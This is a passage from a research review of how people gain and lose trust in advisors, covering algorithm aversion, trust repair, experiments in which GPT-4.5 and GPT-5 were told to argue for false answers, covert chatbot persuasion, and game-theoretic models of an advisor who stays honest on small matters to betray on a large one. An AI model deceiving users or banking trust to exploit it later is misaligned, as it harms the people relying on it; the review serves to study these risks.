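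This explanation cannot account for everyone's choices there, because many people bet on themselves after seeing the model do better. The difference may come from how participants learned about the errors. Forecasters are easy to compare when each one's error is stated, but participants in 2015 had to form an impression from 15 noisy forecasts. If so, a clear summary of both track records might reduce the penalty more than further practice would.

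Only a few experiments have examined repeated choices. In *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use*, Chacon, Kausel and Reyes (2022) note that most research has looked at people's use of algorithms at a single point in time. Lin's laboratory experiment is the clearest test here of whether repetition changes the result, and it supports the view that a one-off bet exaggerates the penalty for algorithms.

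Repeated decisions can also make it harder to tell whose mistake it was. In *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*, Lee and Sinchaisri studied a game in which players run a virtual kitchen and try to finish orders in as few steps as possible. An algorithm derived the counterintuitive tip that a slow worker should cook twice. Only 24–48% of players adopted it, while 83–88% adopted a tip from earlier players that the worker should cook once. Yet 19% of those who received the algorithm's tip reached the best possible result in the last round, compared with fewer than 1% of the others.

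The two tips recommended different things, so the gap in adoption does not measure aversion to algorithms. The players' explanations are more useful. Some said they had tried the algorithm's tip once, got a worse result and dropped it. One player needed 41 steps with the tip and 38 after abandoning it, but others who used it finished in 34, the fewest possible. The tip worked only as part of a suitable plan, so a player could apply it badly and blame the tip.

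People using an AI system built on a language model have more options than the players or the bettors had. *The guarded engagement loop* argues that after an error they may keep using the system but change how they use it. Measuring only whether people choose an algorithm or a human would miss that change. Someone who starts checking every answer has lost some trust, even if they consult the system as often as before.

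## Can lost trust be rebuilt?

Someone who starts double-checking an advisor after a mistake may stop once enough answers turn out right. This recovery, called trust repair, can also come from an explanation, an apology, signs of improvement or more control over how to use the advice. Good performance gives people new evidence about the advisor, whereas more control may lead them to use the advice more without giving them reason to think better of the advisor.

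### Good performance alone

Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, tested whether good advice alone is enough to rebuild trust. Their 87 participants played managers of a flood protection organisation and forecast a river's water level ten times, losing part of their bonus for every centimetre of error. The researchers told one group that the advice came from an algorithm and the other that the same advice came from a human expert, and gave feedback after every round. The advice was badly wrong in round 1, when following it cost participants 30% of their starting money, but good in the other nine rounds.

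Participants did not detectably penalize the algorithm more than the expert for its error. Between rounds 1 and 2, the change in the weight of advice differed by less than 0.01 between the two groups. But with so few people, the margin of error was about ±0.27, so the researchers could have missed a considerable penalty. Between rounds 2 and 10, the algorithm's advice gained 0.28 more weight than the expert's, a large difference when the average weight was 0.36. This difference was only marginally significant (p < .10), but it rose to 0.32 (p < .05) when the researchers accounted for participants' initial expectations.

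Every participant saw the error, so there was no comparison group to show how much the weight on advice would have risen with practice alone. Leffrang and colleagues also calculated the weight from absolute distances, which counts a move away from the advice as a move towards it. The display may have reduced the effect of the bad forecast, since it showed the advisor's average error over the previous 34 periods and participants could see from the start that the forecast was unusual.

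Trust in an automated machine can begin to recover within seconds. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) put 40 people in a driving simulator for three drives of about 15 minutes. The car steered itself, and the drivers could watch videos. In the third drive, the car twice swerved into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds, either early or late in the drive. Drivers rated their trust eight times along the way, on a scale from 1 to 7.

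Trust fell by 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the 20 drivers who experienced early failures, trust was rising again ten seconds after the second swerve ended. It kept rising over the following ratings, and the researchers report a full recovery.

The first two drives tested the effect of risk. One took place in sunshine; in the other, it rained heavily, the car drifted slightly towards the lane marking four times, and drivers believed that half their pay depended on their performance. Average trust was 3.8 in the risky drive and 5.7 in the safe one. In the risky drive, drivers also took manual control more often (3.3 times, compared with 1.3) and spent less of their time looking at the video (27%, compared with 42%). They may have been reacting to the drifting as much as to the danger. Ebinger and colleagues varied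 risk and failure in separate drives, so their experiment does not show whether trust recovers more slowly when more is at stake.

### Explaining the error

In the second experiment in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, 294 South Korean adults imagined taking investment advice from a human or an AI over three rounds. For about two-thirds of them, the advice in round 2 lost money. Half of this group then read an explanation that attributed the loss to causes such as a decline in the biotech sector and stressed diversification. The table shows average trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

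| Experience in round 2 | Trust in round 1 | Trust in round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate advice | 4.60 | 4.88 |
| Error, then an explanation | 4.50 | 4.75 |
| Error, no explanation | 4.55 | 4.73 |

The paper concludes that explanations repair trust, because trust rose more between rounds 2 and 3 among people who received one. But the two groups ended with almost the same level of trust, so the group that received the explanation rose more because it started lower in round 2, before anyone had read the explanation. A group that happens to score low at one measurement tends to score higher at the next, so the explanation may have contributed little.

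Trust also ended above its starting level in all three groups, but people who saw the error finished about 0.14 points below those who did not. An error followed by a repair therefore did not leave people more trusting than if there had been no error. The pattern was similar for human and AI advisers.

After a failure, the cause an advisor gives may matter more than whether it gives an explanation at all. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a robot navigation experiment by Bai and Chen in which explanations repaired trust best when they attributed the failure to external factors, and least well when they attributed it to a lack of integrity. This gives an advisor's makers an incentive to blame circumstances even when they weren't the cause.

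Apologies seem to improve how people feel more than how reliable they expect an advisor to be. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot apologised for its failures with facial expressions and sound. Participants felt better about the interaction, but the apology only partly restored their belief that the robot was reliable. After one failure, 90% were willing to let it try again, compared with 63% after two. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports earlier findings that apologies, explanations and promises become less effective as a robot's failures accumulate, and that breaking a promise reduces trust further.

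An advisor can also point out the error before anyone else does. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a study of social chatbots, self-correction was the only strategy that fixed the error without damaging the chatbot's credibility. Participants took the self-correction as a sign of honesty and saw the error as a good-faith mistake. Some still trusted the chatbot less than before the error.

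### Signs that the advisor is learning

Participants in the original algorithm aversion experiments believed that people learn from their mistakes and algorithms do not. In *Watch Me Improve*, Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when an algorithm visibly improves. They asked 452 people to estimate how many calls a call centre would receive. After eight practice rounds, participants made a ninth estimate that determined their bonus, and revised it after seeing advice from an "industry expert" or "prediction software".

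Some participants first saw the advisor's estimates in the ninth round. Others had seen them throughout practice, along with the correct answers. The advisor's errors stayed at around 5.5% for some participants in this second group and shrank from 12% to 4.5% for others in this group. The table shows the average weight of advice in the ninth round.

| Advisor | Not seen before | Steady errors | Shrinking errors |
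|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Software | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

Participants gave the improving software much more weight than the steady software, although its average error in practice was larger (6.3% against 5.5%). This does not necessarily mean they forgave its early errors. From the fifth round on, its errors were 5.1% or less, which gave participants some reason to expect its next estimate to be more accurate. The human expert gained no such advantage from improving, perhaps because people already expect humans to learn.

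Berger and colleagues measured each person's use of the advice only once, so they did not observe anyone losing trust and regaining it. A system that starts badly and improves is also different from one that fails after a long run of success. In the second case, people have to decide whether the developers have fixed the fault, and a few correct answers may be little evidence that they have.

People differ in how willing they are to trust an AI again after it makes an error. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) sorted people's comments about errors by chatbots built on language models. When the chatbot had made something up, about 14% of responses expressed a belief that AI can improve, and 20% made trust conditional on its future performance. Another 18% described a complete or lasting loss of trust.

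### Letting people adjust the advice

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who ran the original experiments on algorithm aversion, later found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), participants predicted high school students' percentile ranks on a maths test. They could use a statistical model, which they were told was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Of those who had to accept its forecasts unchanged, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

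In a second experiment, with 816 people, even slight control over the model's forecasts raised the share who chose it from 47% to about 70%. The share was almost the same whether people could adjust the forecasts by 10, 5 or only 2 percentiles.

These participants knew that the model made errors but had not yet seen any results. In the third experiment, 818 people made ten forecasts with the model, which only some of them could adjust. They then learned their average error and chose a method for ten more forecasts. Over 80% of each group kept using the model in some way. Among those who had been able to adjust it, 30% chose to use it without adjustments, compared with 12% of those who had not. Control may have improved their opinion of the model. But the people who could not adjust it had made no forecasts of their own, so they had not discovered how inaccurate their own judgment was.

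Letting people adjust forecasts can make them more willing to use forecasts from other people as well as from algorithms. In a further experiment, the option to adjust forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose an algorithm from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%. The same option might make a bad model just as attractive, so its effect on people's choices does not show that an advisor deserves to be followed. Someone who can change a forecast by only 2 percentiles has agreed to follow it almost completely.

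### Do lies do more lasting damage than errors?

The advisors discussed so far made honest mistakes. In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) studied what happens when a human partner also lies. In each round of their game, a participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. If they passed it, it tripled to $18 and the partner decided how much to return. The 262 participants thought they were playing with another person, but the researchers had scripted the partner's moves. The partner returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the next five.

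Before each of the first two rounds, half the participants also received a false message that the partner would return $12. Before round 3, some received an apology, a promise to return $9 every time, or both.

The lies held back the recovery of trust but did not make trust fall any lower. Among people who received no apology or promise, those who had been lied to were as likely to pass the money in round 3 as those who had not, but 36 percentage points less likely by round 6. Schweitzer and colleagues estimated that in the long run about 89% of the undeceived group would pass the money, compared with 52% of the deceived group.

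The paper concludes that trust "never fully recovers" from deception, but this is a projection from four rounds of fair behaviour. The estimated long-run gap is 37 points, but it could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 70.

A promise sped up recovery among people who had not been deceived, making them 58 percentage points more likely to pass the money in round 3. After a lie, the same promise added only about 7 points. It made no long-run difference for people who had not been deceived, because fair behaviour restored their trust just as well without it. An apology alone had no reliable effect on either group, though it included no explanation or compensation.

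It is reasonable for trust to recover more slowly after a lie than after honest mistakes, because a deceiver may give good advice just to win back trust. Suppose a judge is unsure whether an advisor is good, and right 90% of the time, or mediocre, and right 60% of the time. Each success is 1.5 times as likely from the good advisor, so two successes more than double the odds that the advisor is good. If the alternative is instead a deceiver who gives correct advice 85% of the time to win back trust, each success is only 1.06 times as likely from the good advisor, and it takes about 12 successes to double the odds.

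The experiment did not compare lies with honest errors, because even the partner who told no lies took all the money, which looks selfish rather than incompetent. Schweitzer and colleagues describe a closer comparison, a 2004 study by Kim, Ferrin, Cooper and Dirks in which participants judged a job candidate accused of filing an incorrect tax return. An apology led to more trust than a denial when the candidate was accused of incompetence, but a denial led to more trust when the accusation was dishonesty. An apology confirms the accusation, and people may see dishonesty as harder to correct than a lack of skill.

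*How Implicit Beliefs Influence Trust Recovery* found that people who think moral character can change were more willing to trust someone again after an apology and trustworthy behaviour. A short message could shift people towards believing that character can change or that it can't. As with the improving software, past failures counted for less when people thought the other party could change.

The evidence on machines is less direct. Bai and Chen's robot repaired trust least when it attributed its failure to a lack of integrity, but the experiment varied the robot's explanation and did not have it deceive anyone. With a conversational AI, the difference between a lie and an honest error also matters only if users can tell them apart.

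### Do ratings and behaviour recover together?

In the trust game, participants' trust ratings closely matched their behaviour. Only 24 of the 262 participants ever reported more trust in a round when they kept the money than in one when they passed it. Participants faced the same choice in every round and rated their trust straight afterwards, which probably made the match closer.

The drivers went back to their videos as quickly as they had looked up from them, but their reported trust took longer to return. The difference may be smaller than it appears, because the researchers measured the drivers' gaze in one-minute blocks. In the legal task studied by Kahr and colleagues, a late error lowered reported trust but not reliance, so there was no lost reliance to recover.

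Other experiments measured either stated trust or use of the advice, but not both. The investors rated their trust and said what they intended to do, but they made no real decisions, so their answers don't establish whether an explanation brings people back to an advisor. The work on flood forecasts measured how much people used the advice after an error, but not whether they felt they trusted it again.

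Most of these experiments also made recovery easier than in ordinary life, because participants saw how the advisor performed even when they didn't rely on the advisor. In the trust game, people who kept their money still learned that the partner would have returned $9. Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge that this favours recovery, since people who end a relationship after a betrayal may never see the other party behave better.

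None of the main experiments on these routes to recovery brought participants back on another day, and the longest, the trust game, took an hour and a half. These experiments therefore cannot show whether restored trust lasts, or whether people who have forgiven one error react more strongly to the next.

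## Does a conversational AI gain and lose trust in the same way?

Like other advisors, a conversational AI loses influence after errors, but in the most direct experiments so far this happened only when the researchers revealed the correct answers. The AI started with a lot of influence, and its arguments partly made up for a bad record. Most of this evidence comes from four experiments by Jones and colleagues, who report that no earlier study of AI persuasion had systematically varied the AI's accuracy.

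### Five conversations with one advisor

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. They rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. Many questions had a tempting wrong answer, and participants in the first experiment got only 49% right.

For the first four conversations, the researchers usually chose two of the participant's confident answers that were right and two that were wrong. An AI with a perfect record supported the right answers and argued against the wrong ones, while an AI with an all-wrong record did the opposite. Either way, the AI agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice.

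OpenAI's GPT-4.5 played the advisor in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The researchers instructed the model to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could, and allowed it to make things up. They told participants that "the advisor" might not always be correct. Conversations in the first experiment lasted 1.2 minutes on average.

In the fifth conversation, the advisor always argued against the participant's first answer, so the researchers could count how many people switched. Some people who were unsure might have switched anyway. Jones and colleagues estimated how many with a simple formula, in which a confidence of 0 means a pure guess and 1 means certainty:

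chance of switching = (1 − confidence) / 2

The formula gives about 40% at a confidence of 21% and about 3% at a confidence of 95%. No group answered the questions twice without advice, so this baseline is an assumption.

The table shows how many participants switched to the advisor's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment and advisor | Average starting confidence | Feedback | All four right | Two right | None right |
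|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI | 21% | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI | 23% | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI | 95% | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI | 95% | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: One-line hint | 95% | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: One-line hint | 95% | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: AI | 90% | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: Human | 90% | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In the third experiment, the advisor's final answer was always wrong. In the other three, it was right about half the time, whatever its earlier record.

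### What changes when people learn the answers

The first experiment had 123 students, who learned the correct answer after every conversation. An AI that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded far fewer of them than one that had been right four times. It still persuaded 61%, well above the 40% expected by chance. These students rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, which means that many followed an AI they considered unreliable.

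High expectations could explain part of this. Suppose a student arrives believing that AI is right 90% of the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if they had seen nine right answers and one wrong one. Under Beta updating, four errors would lower the estimate to 9/14, or 64%, while four successes would raise it only to 93%. A confidence rating of 21% corresponds to about a 60% chance that the student's own answer is right, so even after four errors the student has a slight reason to follow the AI.

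In the second experiment, 128 other students received no feedback, and the AI's record made no difference to how many of them it persuaded. Persuasion rates were near 90%, so a good record could not have raised them much, but a bad record could still have lowered them. Participants' confidence also moved towards the AI's answer by about the same amount in all three groups (43 to 46 points).

In the third experiment, a tougher test, 420 students were randomly assigned to receive feedback or not. In the fifth conversation, the AI argued against the correct answer that each student was most sure of. With feedback, a perfect record more than tripled the AI's success at persuading students. Without feedback, the AI with the all-wrong record persuaded slightly more students than the AI with the perfect record, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

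Participants without feedback noticed some of the errors. In the second experiment, they said that the AI with the perfect record had made fewer incorrect statements than the others. In the third, when the AI disagreed with participants during the first four conversations, it persuaded 81% of them if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. Yet people who had heard only false arguments followed the AI in the fifth conversation about as often as people who had heard only true ones. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

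The design also made it unusually hard to learn how accurate the AI was without feedback. Pescetelli and Yeung found that people can judge human-like advisors by whether the advisors agree with them on questions they feel sure about. Here, participants felt sure about all four questions but were wrong about two, so they could not use agreement to judge the AI's accuracy. Even among all 30 questions, 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The no-feedback results therefore apply best to subjects where people's intuitions mislead them.

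### Is trust lost or earned?

Jones and colleagues concluded that trust in conversational AI seems to "start high and is lost rather than gained". They had expected participants to start out wary and to rely on the AI more as it proved reliable. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with. After four correct answers it persuaded 90%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

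That comparison understates the benefit of a good record, because true answers were easier to defend and the AI argued for the truth in about 80% of the first conversations but only half of the final ones. The researchers made a second comparison, which they had not planned. The baseline was the first conversations of people whose AI would go on to be right half the time, because in that group the AI was equally likely to argue for a true or a false answer. By this measure, a perfect record raised the AI's success from 74% to 90% (p = .041). When the researchers instead used every first conversation in which the AI disagreed, and adjusted for whether it was right, the increase was less certain (p = .098).

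The third experiment gives stronger evidence that trust can also be gained. An AI that had always been right persuaded 67% of people who had received feedback and 38% of people who had not. An AI that had always been wrong persuaded 21% with feedback and 48% without. Confirmed successes therefore seem to have raised reliance by 29 points, about as much as confirmed errors lowered it. The paper does not test the increase separately, but with around 50 people in each group, it is unlikely to be due to chance.

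These results fit together if we consider how sure people were of their own answers. The AI persuaded almost everyone when they were unsure, so a good record could add little, but when they were nearly certain, a confirmed record made the AI much more persuasive. This may be partly because participants lost confidence in themselves, since those with a reliable AI learned that they had been wrong every time they disagreed with it.

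An AI can also change people's decisions without having a track record. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), by Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 407 people read about a fictional flood barrier and decided whether to approve the budget that experts recommended to address its risks. They then talked to a GPT-5.4 assistant that presented arguments against the experts. Most people who had approved the budget then rejected it, whether or not the assistant used a warm tone or tailored its explanations to their background. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI relied on the assistant more, though they reported less trust in its competence.

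This is weaker evidence of high starting trust than it looks. The assistant spoke last, and it followed a template that ended each answer by encouraging people to reconsider the budget. All the participants heard the counterarguments from an AI, so we don't know whether the same arguments from a person would have worked as well.

### What arguments add to a track record

The third experiment also tested whether the AI needed to argue to persuade people. Some participants saw only a one-line message naming the supposedly correct answer. These hints persuaded 17% of people in the final round, while conversations persuaded 42%. After feedback, the conversational AI with a bad record persuaded 21% of people, about as many as the hint with a good record (25%), so its arguments roughly made up for its errors.

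A good record helped both conversations and hints. It seems to have helped conversations more in percentage points, raising success by 46 points compared with 19 for hints, but hints started from a much lower level. The researchers' main test therefore matters here because it compares odds instead. A perfect record multiplied the odds of persuasion by about 7.6 in conversations and 5.2 in hints, a difference well within the range of chance. A second test, based on changes in confidence, found a larger effect in conversations, but the result was barely significant (p = .049).

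The simplest explanation is that people learned how reliable a signal was, as they might with a warning light, and that the arguments had a separate effect. This doesn't require them to have formed a relationship with the AI, but five short conversations are a poor test of whether one can form.

Conversation also gave people some protection against false answers. Without feedback, hints in the first four rounds were no more persuasive when they were right (25%) than when they were wrong (32%), while arguments for right answers were much more persuasive than arguments for wrong ones. This protection depended on people already being confident. Across the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that arguing for the truth gave the AI an advantage of about 17 percentage points when someone was 90% confident, but only about one point when someone was 50% confident. People probably ask an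 AI mostly about things they are unsure of, where they have the least protection.

The fourth experiment compared how 263 adults recruited online used advice from GPT-5 and from humans. Everyone received feedback. The AI had far more influence when its record was perfect than when it was half right, but a perfect record barely increased the human advisors' influence. Participants thought the AI and human advisors with perfect records had made incorrect statements about equally often, but they rated only the AI as more reliable when its record was perfect (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.3 when it was half right).

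Labeling the advisor as an AI cannot explain this apparent reverse of algorithm aversion, because the researchers did not tell participants whether their advisor was human. Among participants with a human advisor, 53% thought it was an AI, and they were about as likely to be persuaded as those who guessed correctly.

The humans' arguments are a more likely explanation. The human advisors were other participants, who had no special knowledge and argued against their own first answer about half the time. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. When they argued for a correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One of these statements was "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall." An advisor who gives the right answer for an obviously wrong reason may gain little trust, so a knowledgeable human might have gained as much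 trust from a good record as the AI did.

Even expert human persuaders may be less persuasive than AI in a single conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI shifted people's views by 12.9 percentage points, compared with 7.3 for human persuaders. Neither had a track record with the people they were persuading, so the study doesn't show how much experts would gain from having been right before.

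People may also respond differently when they believe they are talking to a machine. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They saw little point in arguing with something they thought could not be persuaded.

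That could help explain why people defer to AI from the start. It does not fit well with the fourth experiment, in which believing that a human advisor was an AI made no detectable difference. But participants in that experiment decided for themselves whether their advisor was a human or an AI, and reported their belief only at the end.

### Can people tell an error from a lie?

After the first experiment, participants rated how likely it was that the advisor's false statements were honest errors, and that someone had instructed the advisor to mislead them. For the AI that had been wrong every time, they rated honest errors 5.7 out of 7 and instruction 5.9. Instruction was the true explanation, since GPT-4.5 could answer the questions correctly when asked to.

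Participants had some evidence that the advisor was trying to mislead them. An ignorant advisor who guesses between two options has a 1 in 16 chance of being wrong four times in a row, while an advisor who is trying to mislead will be wrong every time. An honest advisor might share the participant's misconceptions, but that would explain only two of the four errors, because the participant had been right about the other two questions.

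The similar ratings may reflect reasonable doubt as much as poor judgment. Participants answered the two questions separately, so someone who couldn't decide between the explanations could rate both highly. Participants were also sometimes sensitive to deception. In the third experiment, people who talked to the AI without feedback rated the one that always argued for wrong answers as more deceptive than the one that always argued for right answers, but they followed both equally often.

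A user can still trust an AI on other subjects after it has made a mistake about physics, but if an advisor has been dishonest, its later correct answers should do less to restore trust.

Being misled can even leave people with a better opinion of AI. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers instructed the model to argue either for or against the theory. People who heard the case for it rated the model as more informative and reported more trust in AI than those who heard the case against it. A later correction reversed the effect on beliefs.

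Telling people that a chatbot intends to persuade them might protect them, but the evidence is mixed. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested conversations on 60 British policy issues. This disclosure made the chatbot less persuasive on every issue, by at least 2 points, while a label alone did little. The statistical method pulls the estimates for individual issues towards the average, so the 60 results are not independent.

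In *Just the Facts* (2026), by contrast, an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 9 points even when participants knew it would try to persuade them. This reduction was not detectably smaller than without the warning, but the estimate is uncertain enough that the warning could have weakened the effect by about 6 points. The two findings may therefore be compatible. It may also make sense for a warning to matter less when the AI presents facts that people can assess for themselves.

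### From five conversations to eight weeks

The experiments by Jones and colleagues are better evidence of a record's effects over the next few minutes than over months of use. All five conversations took place in one session, and the researchers measured beliefs immediately afterwards. Three of the four samples were students at a single American university, and nobody earned more for being right. Every question had two options and a definite answer, so the results may not extend to open-ended advice or to politics.

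The model also matters. GPT-4.5 sometimes gave up its assigned position, almost always when that position was false. When it did, it persuaded only 8% of the people who had disagreed with it. GPT-5 never gave up its position in 702 conversations. The results from GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired, may understate how persuasive a model that follows its instructions more closely would be. GPT-5 flattered people much less than GPT-4.5, although flattery in the opening message was associated with more successful persuasion across the experiments.

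An AI's influence can seem more lasting than it is when it is measured immediately. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* followed up with its participants in September 2026 and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Someone who acts on advice right away can still suffer the consequences after the belief has faded.

The longest of these studies to follow people's opinion of the AI itself lasted five days. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to talk with a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One version of the model remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile of the user from a questionnaire, and a third had no personal information. All three groups came to see the model as more competent and useful, felt closer to it and said they were more willing to take its advice.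 The changes were small, between 0.08 and 0.19 standard deviations per session.

Personalisation did little to speed this up. People were at first less willing to take advice from either personalised version, perhaps because they found it presumptuous for a new advisor to act as if it knew them. At the end, the researchers tested over-reliance by having the model suggest unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible. People with a personalised model accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the others did. Those whose model had remembered their conversations accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

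So reported trust can grow without any proof that the advice is good, whereas reliance stayed flat without feedback in the second experiment by Jones and colleagues. The results may differ because the five-day trial asked people how they felt about the advice and did not check whether they followed it in their relationships. The subject may also matter, since relationship advice rarely has an answer that an experimenter can reveal, and people may judge it by how helpful the conversation feels. The trial had no comparison group without the AI, so some of the change could come from answering the same questions every day. About 10% of participants dropped out, and they may have liked the model less.

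Several weeks of use doesn't necessarily give an AI much power over people's opinions. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people access to a chatbot. For one group, it covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while the open conversation shifted it by 21.

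The covert arguments did worse than we'd expect if familiarity alone made people easy to influence, but they depended on users raising the topic, so people who rarely discuss economic policy would have heard few of them. The people who had the open conversation had also already used a chatbot for eight weeks. No group had that conversation without the earlier use, so we can't tell whether those eight weeks made people more receptive.

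## Does trust earned on small matters carry over to consequential ones?

People ask for advice on small matters far more often than on large ones, so most of an advisor's track record comes from decisions that hardly mattered. Most of the experiments described so far don't show whether an advisor who was right about a hundred small things should be trusted on a large one, because every round mattered equally. People seem to extend that trust readily, but the record often doesn't justify it. An advisor may have reason to behave differently when more is at stake, and even an honest advisor needs a very long record to rule out rare failures.

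### An enemy who acts like a friend

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models the decision whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. That person can show reliability only through actions, and becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. The paper also describes when it is worthwhile to "cash in" on such a reputation. *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) summarises the idea as an enemy having an incentive to behave like a friend to gain more opportunities later.

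A simplified example shows how the stakes determine when the enemy cashes in. Suppose an advisor is secretly an enemy and gains whatever the follower loses. Each week the follower asks about a decision worth $10, except that there is a 2% chance that the decision is worth $10,000. Honest advice costs the enemy nothing, but the follower discovers any lie afterwards and never comes back. There is also a 1% chance each week that the relationship ends for some other reason. The enemy should lie only if:

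gain from lying now > expected gain from staying trusted

A $10,000 decision has about a two-thirds chance of coming up before the relationship ends, so staying trusted is worth about $6,600 to the enemy. The enemy therefore gives honest advice on every $10 decision and lies on the first $10,000 one. By then the follower may have had months of good advice.

Months of good advice on small matters are no evidence of an advisor's motives if an enemy would have given the same advice as a friend. A follower who initially thought there was a 10% chance that the advisor was an enemy should still think so. Following the advice on a large decision may be worthwhile anyway. If honest advice gains $10,000 and a lie costs $10,000, following it gains $8,000 on average. If a lie would cost $100,000, following it loses $1,000 on average.

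The follower can limit the damage from a lie by dividing a large decision into parts and seeing the result of each before going on. Someone who invests $10,000 in ten instalments loses only $1,000 to the first lie. The follower can also make continued trust worth more to the advisor than betrayal. In the example, the relationship can be expected to last another 99 weeks, so a fee of just over $100 a week would make honesty more profitable than lying, even on a $10,000 decision. But the fees would add up to the amount at risk, so it may be cheaper to get a second opinion on large decisions, however good the advisor's record is.

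Starting with small decisions helps less than it seems to. It exposes a hostile advisor who will lie over $10, but not one who gives honest advice until the stakes are higher.

Salonen and Wiberg analyze a related game with five equally important rounds. In each round, a board fills a post with one of two candidates. The safe candidate is always worth 0.5 to the board. The more capable one is worth 1 when he follows the board's preferred policy and 0 when he follows the opposite one. The board puts the chance that he shares its aims at one in three, so if there were only one round, it should choose the safe candidate.

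Over five rounds, the board should start with the capable candidate. If he is hostile, he still follows the board's policy for the first three rounds to protect his reputation. A hostile candidate then betrays the board half the time in the fourth round, and always in the fifth if the board hires him. The board's estimate of the probability that the candidate shares its aims stays at one in three through the first three rounds, because he would behave well either way. It rises to one in two only if he also behaves well in the fourth, when a hostile candidate might not have.

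The board still benefits from hiring him. With a hostile candidate, its expected total over the five rounds is about 3.9, compared with 2.5 from the safe one. People can therefore benefit from an advisor they don't fully trust, as long as no single decision matters much more than the rest. If the final round counted 20 times as much, a betrayal there would leave the board 10 worse off than the safe choice would, and the earlier rounds could not make up for it.

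*Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) models repeated advice in which one of the parties chooses how important each decision is. The advisor's aims are known, but the person receiving the advice may be secretly biased. When the possible conflict of interest is large, both sides do best if the stakes start small and grow. A biased recipient then behaves well because there is always more to gain later. The larger the possible conflict, the smaller the stakes should be at first and the faster they should grow.

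The same reasoning should apply to an advisor with hidden motives, although Atakan and colleagues did not model that case. It supports starting small to keep a possibly biased advisor cooperative for longer. But starting small does not make the last and largest decision safe, because the advisor has nothing left to protect after it.

### Experts with a reputation to protect

An advisor can also be well-meaning but less competent than people think. *Dynamic Delegation with Reputation Feedback* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) models an expert who advises a series of clients. In the model, clients try harder to carry out the advice when the expert has a better reputation. One example in the paper is a surgeon who recommends either an operation or more conservative care.

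Suppose a competent surgeon's recommendation to operate is right 90% of the time, and a less competent surgeon's is right 60% of the time. The operation succeeds only if the recommendation was right and the patient follows the recovery programme. If half of patients follow the programme, 55% of the competent surgeon's operations fail, compared with 70% of the less competent surgeon's, so a failure is only 1.3 times as likely with the less competent surgeon. If 90% of patients follow it, the failure rates are 19% and 46%, so a failure is 2.4 times as likely with the less competent surgeon. In both cases, a success is 1.5 times as likely with the competent surgeon.

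Failure damages a surgeon's reputation more when patients trust the surgeon, because they can't blame it on their own lack of effort. Lukyanov and Vlasova show that experts should therefore recommend the risky option less often as their reputation grows, and that the risky option should succeed more often when they do recommend it. This result holds only if failures reveal at least as much about competence as successes do.

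A trusted expert may give overly cautious advice on a serious matter, because a failed operation would harm the expert's reputation and an operation that never happens would not. This is nearly the opposite of the danger in Sobel's theory. Lukyanov and Vlasova propose a bonus for success to correct the excess caution. Their predictions come from a mathematical model, though they cite evidence that patients follow treatment more closely when they trust their clinician.

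### Good advice on easy questions

The most relevant experiments concern human financial advisors. In *Individual Judgment and Trust Formation*, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2014) asked why people keep trusting an advisor whose advice turns bad. They cite a field study by Australia's financial regulator in which over 80% of consumers trusted the advisor they had met, although only 5% had received good advice. They also cite research in which advisors first supported a client's existing strategy, then ended up recommending a very different one.

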